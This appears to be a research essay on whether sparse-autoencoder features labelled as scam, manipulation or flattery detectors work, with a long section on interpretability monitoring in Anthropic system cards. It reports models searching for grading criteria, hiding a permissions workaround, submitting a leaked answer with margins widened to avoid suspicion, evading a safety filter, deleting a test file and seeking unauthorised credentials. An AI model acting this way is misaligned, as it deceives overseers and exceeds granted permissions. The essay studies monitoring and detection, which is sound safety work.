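The feature could, however, be tracking a mismatch between the email and the note, which can also come from an honest mistake. In a further version, the note would say that 555 0197 belongs to a florist and that a bank clerk keeps mistyping the number. The email would still be wrong, but nobody would be trying to deceive anyone. The feature should be inactive here if it tracks deceptive intent, and stay active if it tracks errors.

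Real emails don't come with such a note, so the test also needs a version with ordinary clues. *ChatSpamDetector* (2024), which used GPT-4 to detect phishing, describes the sender's address as the most important factor in judging whether an email is authentic. Giving the scams a false address would make the test more realistic. But a feature could then pass just by detecting odd-looking addresses, so using both versions is more useful than using either alone.

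Some published studies include part of this design, but none of them tests a feature on all four kinds of email. One team studying attention heads in a phishing detector added urgent language to legitimate emails, which is the comparison between the two genuine rows. For sycophancy, Vennemeyer and colleagues crossed agreement with whether the user was right. Shen and colleagues crossed the type of hidden incentive with personalization, but measured only behavior. Jaipersaud and colleagues examined activations, but their labels don't record whether the persuader was honest, and they mention deception and manipulation only as subjects for future work.

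## The "strategic manipulation" feature in Claude Mythos Preview

Showing that a model is itself manipulating someone would require a manipulation feature that is active without steering. Anthropic has reported something close to this for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and risks, describes a feature labeled "strategic manipulation" that was active during some of the model's misbehavior. In one of these cases, however, the model was searching through files and had nobody to manipulate.

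### How Anthropic flagged transcripts

Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through an early version of the model. It then monitored transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The method had five steps:

1. List concepts of concern, such as deception, reward hacking and distress, and use pairs of contrasting texts to find features for them. Add any notable features that turn up in studies of individual transcripts.
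2. Sample transcripts at intervals during training, and record each feature's highest activation anywhere in the transcript.
3. Flag the transcript if this maximum is in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
4. Have Claude group the flagged transcripts, and discard groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
5. Filter the remaining groups for worrying behavior, and review the worst by hand.

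The fourth step deals with a problem that also affects the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which may be active on text that only discusses scams or deceit. Because of this step, though, readers can't tell from the published cases how often a feature is active when nothing is wrong. Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts it flagged or discarded.

The threshold in the third step is relative, so each feature will flag about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set, even if the model never misbehaves. Together, 100 independent features would flag $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of them. Long transcripts are also more likely to exceed a threshold by chance. If one token in 100,000 exceeds it, a transcript of 1,000 tokens has about a 1% chance of being flagged, and one of 50,000 tokens has about a 39% chance. Anthropic doesn't mention adjusting for length. The method can still help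 choose which transcripts to read, but a flag on its own is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

Anthropic fixed some of the training problems it found this way, but it never used feature activations as a direct training signal. This was wise, because penalizing a model for a high activation might teach it to misbehave in ways the feature doesn't detect.

### Where the feature was active

In the episode the feature flagged, the model searched for files about how its task would be scored and eventually found the grading criteria.

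Two other episodes occurred while Anthropic employees were using early versions of the model for coding. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, found a workaround, and set it up to remove itself afterwards. Features for strategic manipulation were active during this cleanup. The model had written in a comment that the cleanup would keep later file comparisons tidy, a reason Anthropic considers technically plausible.

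In the other, the model had instructions not to read certain records, which contained the answer to its task. It ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer by accident. It then submitted the answer without disclosing this, and widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight." Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active then, but no worrying features were active when it wrote the search.

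This contrast is useful because the task and the user stayed the same while the model's behavior changed. But the model also started writing about how suspicious its answer would look, so the features may have been responding to those words. Anyone reading the model's reasoning could have caught this cover-up without an SAE.

Anthropic has not seen such cover-ups in the final version of the model. In both cases it refers to strategic manipulation "features", plural, so some of these may be different from the feature that was active during the file search.

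### Manipulation, gaming or scheming

Going by its label, the feature could represent at least three things: manipulating people, gaming a situation by exploiting its rules, or scheming (pursuing a hidden plan). The table shows what each interpretation predicts for three invented cases.

| Case | Manipulating people | Gaming a situation | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant openly tries to guilt a customer into keeping a subscription | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
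| An agent tells its user about a loophole in a quiz's scoring, then uses it | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| An agent secretly copies files that it was told to leave alone | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

The file search fits gaming best. It would also fit scheming if the model was concealing the search, but Anthropic doesn't say it was. The leaked-answer episode fits all three interpretations, because the model exploited the leak, hid it and gave its reader a false impression. The published cases therefore count against the narrowest interpretation, manipulating people, but don't show which of the other two is right.

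One control for the file search would be an episode in which the user asks the model to find the grading criteria, so the model could run the same commands with permission. If the feature were just as active, it would be tracking the topic of grading or the act of searching.

The card also describes a test in which Anthropic instructed the model to work sponsored products into its cooking advice without disclosing the sponsorship. Anthropic used the test to study whether the model suspected it was being evaluated, and the card doesn't report whether the strategic manipulation feature was active. One could compare the feature's activation with and without the instruction to hide the sponsorship, as with the assistant that befriends customers to sell them insurance.

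These distinctions matter because other people are already relying on the label. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* mentions the strategic manipulation features when discussing the problems the model poses for AI control. If the features represent gaming, they are still relevant to that risk, but much less relevant to whether a model will scam someone.

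### Describing activations in words

As a second check, Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, a language model that describes the activation at a single token in words. Anthropic trained an earlier version of Mythos Preview to do this. The verbalizer isn't limited to a fixed dictionary of features, so it can describe combinations of ideas that no single feature represents.

When the model cleaned up its permissions workaround, the verbalizer described the step as "cleanup to avoid detection," which contradicts the innocent reason in the model's comment. In another episode, a safety filter blocked something the model tried to put in a script, and the model planned a workaround. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that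 doing so was wrong. A secrecy or manipulation feature may therefore be active even when a model does not represent its actions as wrong.

In another case, the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify any. The verbalizer mentioned a grader at about 10% of tokens, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for awareness of graders and suspects that the SAE's dictionary is too small. This suggests another explanation for the file search. An SAE with no feature for "working out how I will be graded" has to reconstruct that part of the activation from its other features, and "strategic manipulation" may have been the closest match.

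Verbalizers can also produce false details, so Anthropic puts more trust in concepts that come up consistently, especially across several tokens. This reduces random errors but not systematic bias, such as a tendency to describe any deleted file as destroyed evidence. The verbalizer also reads activations from the same model as the SAE, so the same suspicious-sounding topic could cause errors in both. One check would be to apply the verbalizer to an episode in which the user asked for the same cleanup and count how often its output still mentions avoiding detection.

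### When amplifying a feature prevents the act

Anthropic reports no steering experiment for the strategic manipulation feature, but it reports one for a feature labeled "unsafe and risky code." In the episode used for that experiment, an employee asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the necessary credentials and searched for some it hadn't been given. The feature was active on and off throughout, most strongly when the model suggested the riskiest method.

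Anthropic reran this episode many times while adding or subtracting the feature's direction at every token. Subtracting it made the model continue the task by ordinary means, without considering the risky search. Adding a moderate amount also made the search less common, because the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to go on. This happened at steering strengths well below those that made the output incoherent.

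In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misbehavior more common, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. A toy example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The chance that a model commits an act is the chance that it considers the act, multiplied by the chance that it then doesn't refuse.

| Steering | Considers the act | Refuses after considering it | Commits the act |
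|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| None | 60% | 10% | 54% |
| Mild positive | 90% | 20% | 72% |
| Strong positive | 95% | 95% | 5% |

Anthropic thinks the feature represents both manipulation and its negative connotation, so that at low strength it brings the idea to mind, while at high strength the connotation triggers guilt or refusal. As evidence, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature's direction were all for unpleasant, agitated emotions, with "hateful," "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top.

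This is suggestive, but each of those three had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature direction, and so accounts for less than 2% of its squared length. The ten vectors are probably also similar to one another, and if so, they provide much less evidence than ten independent vectors would.

A simpler possibility is that adding "unsafe code" at every token, including those of the user's request, just makes the request look dangerous, and Anthropic has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. The disapproval would then come from the model's later layers and not from the feature. One could test this by removing the part of the feature's direction that it shares with the unpleasant emotions and steering with the rest. If refusals remained just as common, the emotional connotation would not be causing them.

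On either explanation, researchers can learn little about a scam or manipulation feature by steering it at only one strength. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a scam email with its scam feature at ten times the observed maximum, although the "unsafe code" result might have suggested it would refuse. The two experiments used different models, features and steering methods, so they don't contradict each other. But they show why researchers should test a range of strengths and count refusals separately from harmful acts. The amount of disapproval may also vary between features. Claude 3 Sonnet's praise feature produced flattery rather than a refusal, perhaps because training discourages flattery less than fraud.

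Turning a scam feature down could also backfire. Subtracting the "unsafe code" feature was harmless in Anthropic's episode because the model had an honest way to continue the task. There is no honest way to write a phishing email, and a model that no longer detects phishing in the request might write it. A safe setting might also stop being safe, because Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during training.

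### Later system cards

Two later cards, from May and June 2026, name no feature for manipulation or flattery in their sections on the models' internals. (Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 followed in September, with a *System Card* (2026) of their own.)

The closest case to flattery is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the May model. A feature labeled "not legitimate" was active when the model, without steering, sycophantically abandoned a correct claim because the user objected. However, Anthropic found the feature by having a Claude-based investigator search transcripts of bad behavior for features that conflicted with the model's stated reasoning. In a large dictionary, such a search could easily find a suggestive label by chance. Like Baez and colleagues, Anthropic reports no control in which the model accepts a valid correction.

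For the June model, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes monitoring mainly with probes and verbalizers. Anthropic tried again to measure awareness of graders with SAEs, and failed again. It then built steering vectors for this awareness from contrasting prompts. Subtracting them made the model less likely to advertise its good conduct or announce that it was following instructions, and also lowered its reward. These habits are, or at least look like, attempts to impress a grader, so the result is some causal evidence about gaming. A similar experiment with the strategic manipulation feature would show whether it affects the model's behavior.

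The June card also shows that a manipulation signal can refer to someone other than the model. A writer who was furious about errors in a draft swore at Mythos 5. The model's visible reasoning described the complaints as legitimate, but the verbalizer's output referred to "the user's escalating manipulation attempt." If the complaints were fair, the writer was being abusive but not necessarily manipulative, so the verbalizer may have confused rudeness with manipulation, as GPT-4 did with film dialogues. Even if the description was right, the manipulator was the user. A monitor for manipulative models would need to establish who is manipulating whom, for example by comparing activations on this conversation with those on one where the model bullies the writer.

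## Whether a feature's label predicts what it detects and causes

A label such as "strategic manipulation" or "scam emails" suggests that the feature will be active when manipulation or fraud occurs, and that turning the feature up or down will change how much manipulation or fraud the model produces. Nobody has tested either prediction thoroughly for those two features. Tests of other features, mostly in smaller open models, suggest that labels often predict both poorly, although the same dictionary may contain a better feature under another label.

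### Deception features during lies

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) puts models in a game where lying is the easiest way to win. The game is adapted from Secret Hitler, in which players have hidden loyalties. The model reads an invented record of the first five rounds and learns that it is the Fascist Leader, who wins at once if elected president. In the sixth round it is a candidate, and two other players ask it directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them.

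All 38 models lied at least once. Grok 3 lied in 2 of 10 trials, while some models lied in every trial, but these rates are rough because each model had only 2 to 30 trials. The prompt instructs the model to play "ruthlessly to win", so a lie may show only that the model understood the game, and DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that they can't draw conclusions about spontaneous deception. The game is still useful for testing features because anyone can check whether the speech is false without looking at activations.

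The team searched the labels of a Gemma 2 dictionary for words such as "deception" and "manipulation". Features labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. An appendix describes two of these four as "consistently flagged", which is hard to reconcile with their inactivity unless "flagged" refers to the label search. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

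This is roughly what we would expect if the features represent topics. A player who says "I am a Liberal" and promises openness isn't talking about betrayal or misinformation. The secrecy feature isn't good evidence of lying either, because the rules refer repeatedly to hidden roles, and the feature may be just as active when an honest player speaks.

The team tested steering on Llama 3.3 70B, using a version of the game with snails and slugs in place of political parties. They adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, identity and similar concepts, on a scale from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (maximized). The model still claimed to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method worked for at least one topic.

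However, the paper doesn't report which features were active in Llama. If the deception features were already inactive during the lies, as in Gemma, suppressing them could hardly have changed anything, and the steering failure would add little evidence beyond the detection failure.

The paper reports three exceptions. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented lying but badly damaged the text. Maximizing a feature labeled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it was otherwise honest, which roughly fits the label. Maximizing "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies, an effect that would be hard to predict from the label. The paper gives no rates for these effects, and a search through more than 100 features could turn up a few odd results by chance.

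### Whether the label or the feature failed

To find out what went wrong, one could rerun the game with the model assigned to the Liberals and supply exactly the same speech. "I am a Liberal" is now true, so any difference in activation must come from the assigned role. One could then try to distinguish the true speeches from the false ones with the features labeled for deception, with the best feature in the whole dictionary (chosen using some of the games), and with a probe trained on the raw activations. The remaining games would be used for testing.

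| Labeled features | Best feature chosen with examples | Probe | Most likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Succeeds | Succeeds | The labels |
| Fail | Fails | Succeeds | The dictionary |
| Fail | Fails | Fails | The layer doesn't represent the difference, or there are too few examples |

The game provides evidence only for the first column. In a separate experiment on insider trading, DeLeeuw and colleagues examined features without relying on their labels. They gave Llama 149 prompts, separated the replies that made an illegal trade from those that refused, and found that the feature activations formed distinct clusters. The features that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns". Text about an honest trade based on public news might well activate the same features, so the clusters may reflect trading rather than dishonesty.

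For more ordinary concepts, *AxBench* has results for all three columns. It took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for features in two Gemma 2 models and had a language model write texts containing each one. Some of the negative examples were difficult because they used a related word in a different sense. The table shows the average AUROC across concepts, where 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | AUROC |
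|---|---|
| The feature whose label names the concept | 0.695 |
| A word-counting classifier | 0.914 |
| The best feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 |
| Prompting a language model to rate the text | 0.929 |
| A probe | 0.940 |
| A difference between average activations | 0.942 |

The increase from 0.695 to 0.917 suggests that the lower score was mainly due to the labels. The dictionary usually contained a feature that detected the concept fairly well, but a different feature had the matching label. For example, a feature labeled "fraud" might respond mainly to court reports, while one labeled "bank transfers" responds to most scam letters. Searching with examples would find the second feature. *AxBench* also notes that automatic labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas.

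The search for each concept's feature used 144 labeled examples. The same examples can be used to train a probe, which did slightly better than the chosen feature. Counting words did almost as well as the feature, partly because texts written by a language model tend to have telltale vocabulary. A scam feature should therefore outperform word counting before anyone credits it with detecting deception.

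### Features against probes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers built on features with ones built on raw activations, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. Their 113 datasets include spam text messages, fake news, clickbait and hate speech, but none is about con artistry.

For each task, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They also trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, from logistic regression, a standard probe, to small neural networks. They then simulated a practitioner who tries every classifier and keeps the one that does best on validation data. When the options included feature classifiers, the practitioner chose them for 14 tasks and did slightly worse on new data overall than without them.

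Kantamneni and colleagues tested features with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes, and with up to half the labels flipped at random. On average, features gave no advantage in any of these conditions, though they might be expected to help most when training data are poor because they should already correspond to meaningful concepts. Features often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts were in another language or style. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (AUROC 0.99) but scored only 0.64 on French prompts because it was inactive on the French phrase. A feature chosen with English scams might similarly miss French ones, and its label might not indicate this.

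Some labels were wrong. One feature identified Italian concepts with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the labels for "Italy" would have missed it.

These classifiers use only the last token, but manipulation often builds up over a whole conversation. On a subset of the tasks, taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text raised the share of tasks that features won from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share dropped to 8.7% when the competing methods included a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

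In one test of recognizing grammatical sentences, a single feature had a clear advantage over a probe trained on the dataset's labels. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of those labels, and on the disputed sentences the feature agreed with the vote considerably more often than the probe did. This could matter for manipulation, where annotators often disagree, because an SAE learns its features without labels and so can't learn the annotators' mistakes. But this is only one dataset, and features gave no such advantage when the label errors were random.

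### When scams are rare

Even an accurate feature can produce mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare. Suppose that a scam feature is active on 95% of scams and 1% of genuine emails, and that one email in 1,000 is a scam. (These rates are invented.) Out of 100,000 emails, 100 are scams, and the feature is active on 95 of them. It is also active on 999 of the 99,900 genuine emails. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

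$$P(\text{scam} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 9\%$$

The result depends heavily on how common scams are, even though the feature stays the same.

| Share of emails that are scams | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it compares a random scam with a random genuine email, regardless of how common scams are. *AxBench* therefore also tested detectors with about 1% positive examples, using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of positive examples found. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the labeled features' average score fell from about 0.70 on balanced data to 0.24. For detectors based on the difference between average activations, the score fell only from 0.92 to 0.75.

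At least half the alarms in the invented example would be real only if the feature were active on no more than about one genuine email in 1,050. Another option is to add a second detector with the same error rates and raise an alarm only when both flag an email. If the two detectors' errors were independent, 90% of alarms would be real. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, since a bank's genuine fraud warning could easily trigger both detectors.

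The last row of the table may be closest to monitoring an assistant's own replies. If one reply in a million were a scam, only about one in 10,500 alarms would be correct.

### One feature at several strengths

Steering demonstrations usually change one feature at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that this covers only one cell of a grid. They fill in the rest by varying the strength, steering with several features together, and steering with random directions that change the activations by a similar amount.

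Their clearest example is feature 3997 in Gemma 2 2B. Based on the texts that activated it most, they labeled it as a disclaimer about being an AI, with comparisons to humans. They asked the model introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, and subtracted the feature's direction at every token, scaled to about a quarter of the activations' typical length.

| Measure | Unsteered | Feature subtracted |
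|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 97.2% | 61.1% |
| Replies written mainly as "we" | 5.6% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from 36 replies. The steered text was as varied as the unsteered text, so the change to "we" wasn't a sign that the model was breaking down. At twice this strength, word variety fell to about a third of its normal level, so testing only that strength could have missed the clean effect.

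Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes when the feature is normally active, not what its direction causes. That goes a little too far for this feature, because subtracting it did reduce disclaimers, as the label predicts. But the label gives no reason to expect the model to start writing as "we". Similarly, subtracting a flattery feature might reduce praise and also change something nobody thought to measure.

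It is unclear how common such effects are. For a disclaimer feature in Qwen3 1.7B, a contemplative voice replaced the disclaimers, but only 12 of 96 replies were free of heavy repetition. A standard check for broken text, which looks for very short replies and immediate repetition, flagged none of the 96. A search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other clean case.

In Qwen, suppressing any one of three features related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder did not harm a recipe for tomato soup. Suppressing all three together left some recipes with their usual layout but meaningless codes in place of content. This happened in 7 of 72 replies across all the prompts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions of matched size and none of 360 for other sets of three features. Features can therefore compensate for one another, so suppressing deception features one at a time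 might fail. This may help explain why the model in the snail game kept lying.

In the snail game, suppressing three features together occasionally stopped the lies, but it also damaged the text. Repeating the test with a random direction of matched size would help show whether the features mattered for lying or the model had just become unable to play.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

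*AxBench* also compares ways to make a model work a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($c$), follows the instruction ($i$) and reads fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

or zero if any rating is zero.

*Steering LLMs?* uses the same scoring and gives two examples. With an alcohol feature turned up, a model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user to drink responsibly. That answer's ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. With a China feature turned up, a model asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, responded with a guide to Beijing. That answer scored 0 for following the instruction, and therefore 0 overall.

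The table gives some of the average scores from *AxBench*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

| Method | Score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| Steering vector | 0.239 |
| Labeled feature | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.157 |

Choosing features with examples greatly improved detection but not steering, so a good detector isn't necessarily a good control.

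*Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) is a partial rebuttal. It uses posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For every feature and tag, it measures how well the share of tokens on which the feature is active predicts the tag. It discards rare tags, as well as features that seem to have little influence on the output, then keeps the 50 best matches. Gemma 2 9B steered with these features scored about as well on several of the websites' topics as it had with LoRA in *AxBench* (0.602 and 0.580), though prompting still worked better.

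Selection helps here because the method keeps only pairs in which the feature clearly matches the topic, whereas *AxBench* relied on the automatic labels. Filtering for influence on the output made only a modest difference, so most of the benefit seems to come from the matching. Bohacek and colleagues reduced sycophancy with features they likewise chose using graded examples rather than existing labels.

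But the method chooses the topics along with the features. It shows that some features steer well toward their topics, but one may not be able to find such a feature for a topic chosen in advance, such as flattery or false urgency. The new topics also seem easier, because prompting scored higher on them too. The LoRA scores come from the original *AxBench* concepts, so they aren't directly comparable. The method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well. *Steering LLMs?* describes feature steering as "controlled damage" and as more useful for research than for products.

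### Finding concepts that nobody specified

The researchers chose the concepts in advance in both *AxBench* and the 113 tasks, so neither tests the use that Peng and colleagues recommend for SAEs, which is finding concepts that nobody specified. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets gives a modest example of that use. A single feature distinguished human text from text written by ChatGPT with an AUROC of 0.82, and it was active mainly on punctuation. This led the researchers to notice that the AI texts were more likely to end in a period and the human texts in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about authorship. A collection of scam emails could have a similar flaw, for example if all the genuine emails came from one company and had the same footer.

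The researchers later found that they could have discovered the problem without an SAE, because an ordinary probe run over 2.8 million tokens of other text was also most active on punctuation. They still consider features more practical, since sites such as Neuronpedia already provide labels and example texts. A dictionary can also reveal many separate properties of a dataset, whereas a single probe combines whatever distinguishes the classes into one direction.

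An occasional bad label does less harm if features are used mainly to form hypotheses, provided that someone reads the texts that activate the feature before believing the label. An investigator who trusted the Italian feature's label, for example, would have wrongly looked for scientists.

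## Whether these features persist across dictionaries, training runs and model sizes

Every scam or flattery feature in Claude 3 Sonnet comes from a dictionary that Anthropic trained once, on one version of one model. A larger dictionary might split the feature into narrower ones, and one trained from a different random start might not contain it. Training the model further, or switching to another model, could also change what activates the feature and what effect it has.

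Researchers can compare two dictionaries for the same layer of one model by measuring the angles between their features' directions. Different models often represent each token with different numbers of values, so researchers have to compare when the features are active instead.

### Larger dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues counted the features in their three dictionaries that never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

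| Dictionary | Features | Never active | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many active ones. Some of the inactive features may just be rare. A feature that is active on an average of one token in 20 million has a 61% chance of never being active in a sample of this size, so a feature for an unusual kind of fraud could easily be among the inactive ones.

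A larger dictionary often splits a concept into more specific features, which is called feature splitting. One San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary corresponds to two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary. A larger dictionary can also cover concepts that a smaller one lacks. The 4M and 34M dictionaries have earthquake features, but the team found nothing similar in the 1M dictionary.

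Whether a concept gets its own feature depends heavily on how common it is. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary with $N$ active features has roughly an even chance of including a feature for a concept that appears once in $N$ tokens. By this rule, if invoice fraud came up once in 5 million tokens, it would probably have its own feature only in their largest dictionary. The rule may not hold for scams, because it comes from concepts with one-word names and no single word identifies a scam.

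The model may also represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. A model can represent something specific by combining broader features, so it might represent invoice fraud with one feature for invoices and another for deceit.

The team doesn't report whether the scam email, phishing or sycophantic praise feature has a counterpart in the other two dictionaries. The sarcastic praise feature from the largest dictionary might be a fragment of the broader praise feature from the smallest. A high cosine similarity between the two features would support this.

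### How a general scam feature could miss cases

A small dictionary might have one feature that is active on every kind of scam, while a larger one has separate features for lottery scams, romance scams and invoice fraud. Someone who replaces the old feature with only its closest match, say the lottery feature, would miss romance scams and invoice fraud. To catch all three kinds, they would have to find and monitor all three features.

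Absorption is harder to notice. The larger dictionary still has a general scam feature, but that feature stays off when a more specific one is active. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trace this to the sparsity penalty. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be a direction of length 1 that is present in every scam, and $\mathbf{v}$ a direction of length 1, at a right angle to it, that is present only in invoice fraud. The activation for an invoice scam is then $\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{v}$. An SAE can reproduce it exactly in two ways:

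| Encoding | Strengths | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ | 1 and 1 | $2\lambda$ |
| One feature, $(\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{v})/\sqrt{2}$ | $\sqrt{2}$ | $1.41\lambda$ |

The single feature gives a lower loss, so training tends to produce an invoice fraud feature that includes the general scam direction. The general feature then has to stay off on invoice fraud, or the reconstruction would count $\mathbf{g}$ twice.

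Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. An SAE recovered all four known features when they occurred independently. But when one feature could occur only together with a second, more general one, the SAE's version of the general feature did not activate whenever the specific one was present.

They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One feature was active on most words that start with "S" but not on "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the first feature's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of this direction. When they removed this component, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on whether the model named the right first letter.

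"A is for Absorption" describes a problem in which a general feature fails to activate on some examples because a more specific feature activates instead. Every SAE tested showed this absorption, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't solve it. The paper warns that absorption makes single features unreliable for tracking deceptive behavior. Its experiments on language models involve only first letters, so nobody knows how much absorption affects scam features. But absorption happens when one concept is a kind of another, and invoice fraud is a kind of scam just as "short" is a kind of word starting with "S".

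Testing may not reveal that a general scam feature misses one kind of scam. Suppose the feature detects every scam except invoice fraud. If invoice fraud makes up 5% of the scams in the test collection, the feature detects 95% of them. In a company's accounts department, where invoice fraud might make up 80% of scams, the same feature would detect 20%. Its label wouldn't reveal the gap either, because the texts that activate it most would all be scams. The label of the separate invoice fraud feature might mention only invoices.

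One way to find such gaps is to train a probe on many kinds of scam and read the scams that the probe detects but the feature misses. If another feature is active on most of these and its direction overlaps with the probe's, absorption is the likely explanation. Chanin and colleagues also built classifiers from one feature, then two, and so on. A large improvement from adding a feature suggests that the concept is split across several features.

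### New random seeds

An SAE starts training with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and compared the resulting dictionaries. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of their features. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42%.

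To count shared features, they paired each feature with exactly one in the other dictionary, choosing the pairs that maximized the average cosine similarity. They did this once with encoder weights and once with decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

This threshold is far above chance, but features that meet it can still differ in what they represent. Suppose one dictionary has orthogonal features for urgency, $\mathbf{u}$, and warmth, $\mathbf{w}$. Another has $(\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{w})/\sqrt{2}$, for warm urgency, and $(\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{w})/\sqrt{2}$, for cold urgency. Urgency has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with cold urgency, and warmth has the same with warm urgency, so both features would count as shared. But a con artist's friendly pressure might activate both features in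 the first dictionary and only warm urgency in the second. Conversely, a feature that blends three such properties equally has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as unshared even though both dictionaries cover the same properties.

Something like this seems to happen in practice. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They searched for a counterpart to each feature in the other dictionaries, again with a threshold of 0.7, and on average found one in about 75% of them. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries) and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models, dictionary sizes and criteria differ.

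The unstable features from different runs mostly lay in the same region of activation space, which had fewer effective dimensions than the region containing the stable features. The runs therefore seem to have divided that region into different features. If this is also true of scam features, a classifier that combines several of them would probably transfer to a new dictionary better than any single feature.

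Removing unstable features also damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The labels of unstable features more often described fragments of words, while those of stable features more often described phrases and broader themes. This is weak evidence that a scam feature would be stable if it really tracks a theme. But unstable features also tended to be active less often, and a scam feature may rarely be active because scams are rare in ordinary text.

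The share of stable features depends heavily on the type of SAE. With the older kind, which uses a sparsity penalty like the one in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, 76% to 81% of GPT-2 features were stable. With SAEs that keep only the K strongest features, 50% to 62% were stable, although these SAEs reconstructed the activations better. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with the older kind. The Claude 3 Sonnet features may therefore be more reproducible than the 30% figure for Llama suggests. But overlap also falls as dictionaries grow, and the largest Claude dictionary has 256 times as many features as the Llama ones. Templeton and colleagues don't report a second training run with a new seed.

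Training on more data makes SAE features more reproducible, up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features passed a strict matching test. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A dictionary can therefore do well on standard measures and still contain few reproducible features. More data also didn't reliably reduce absorption. In experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues with up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features leveled off at about 8%.

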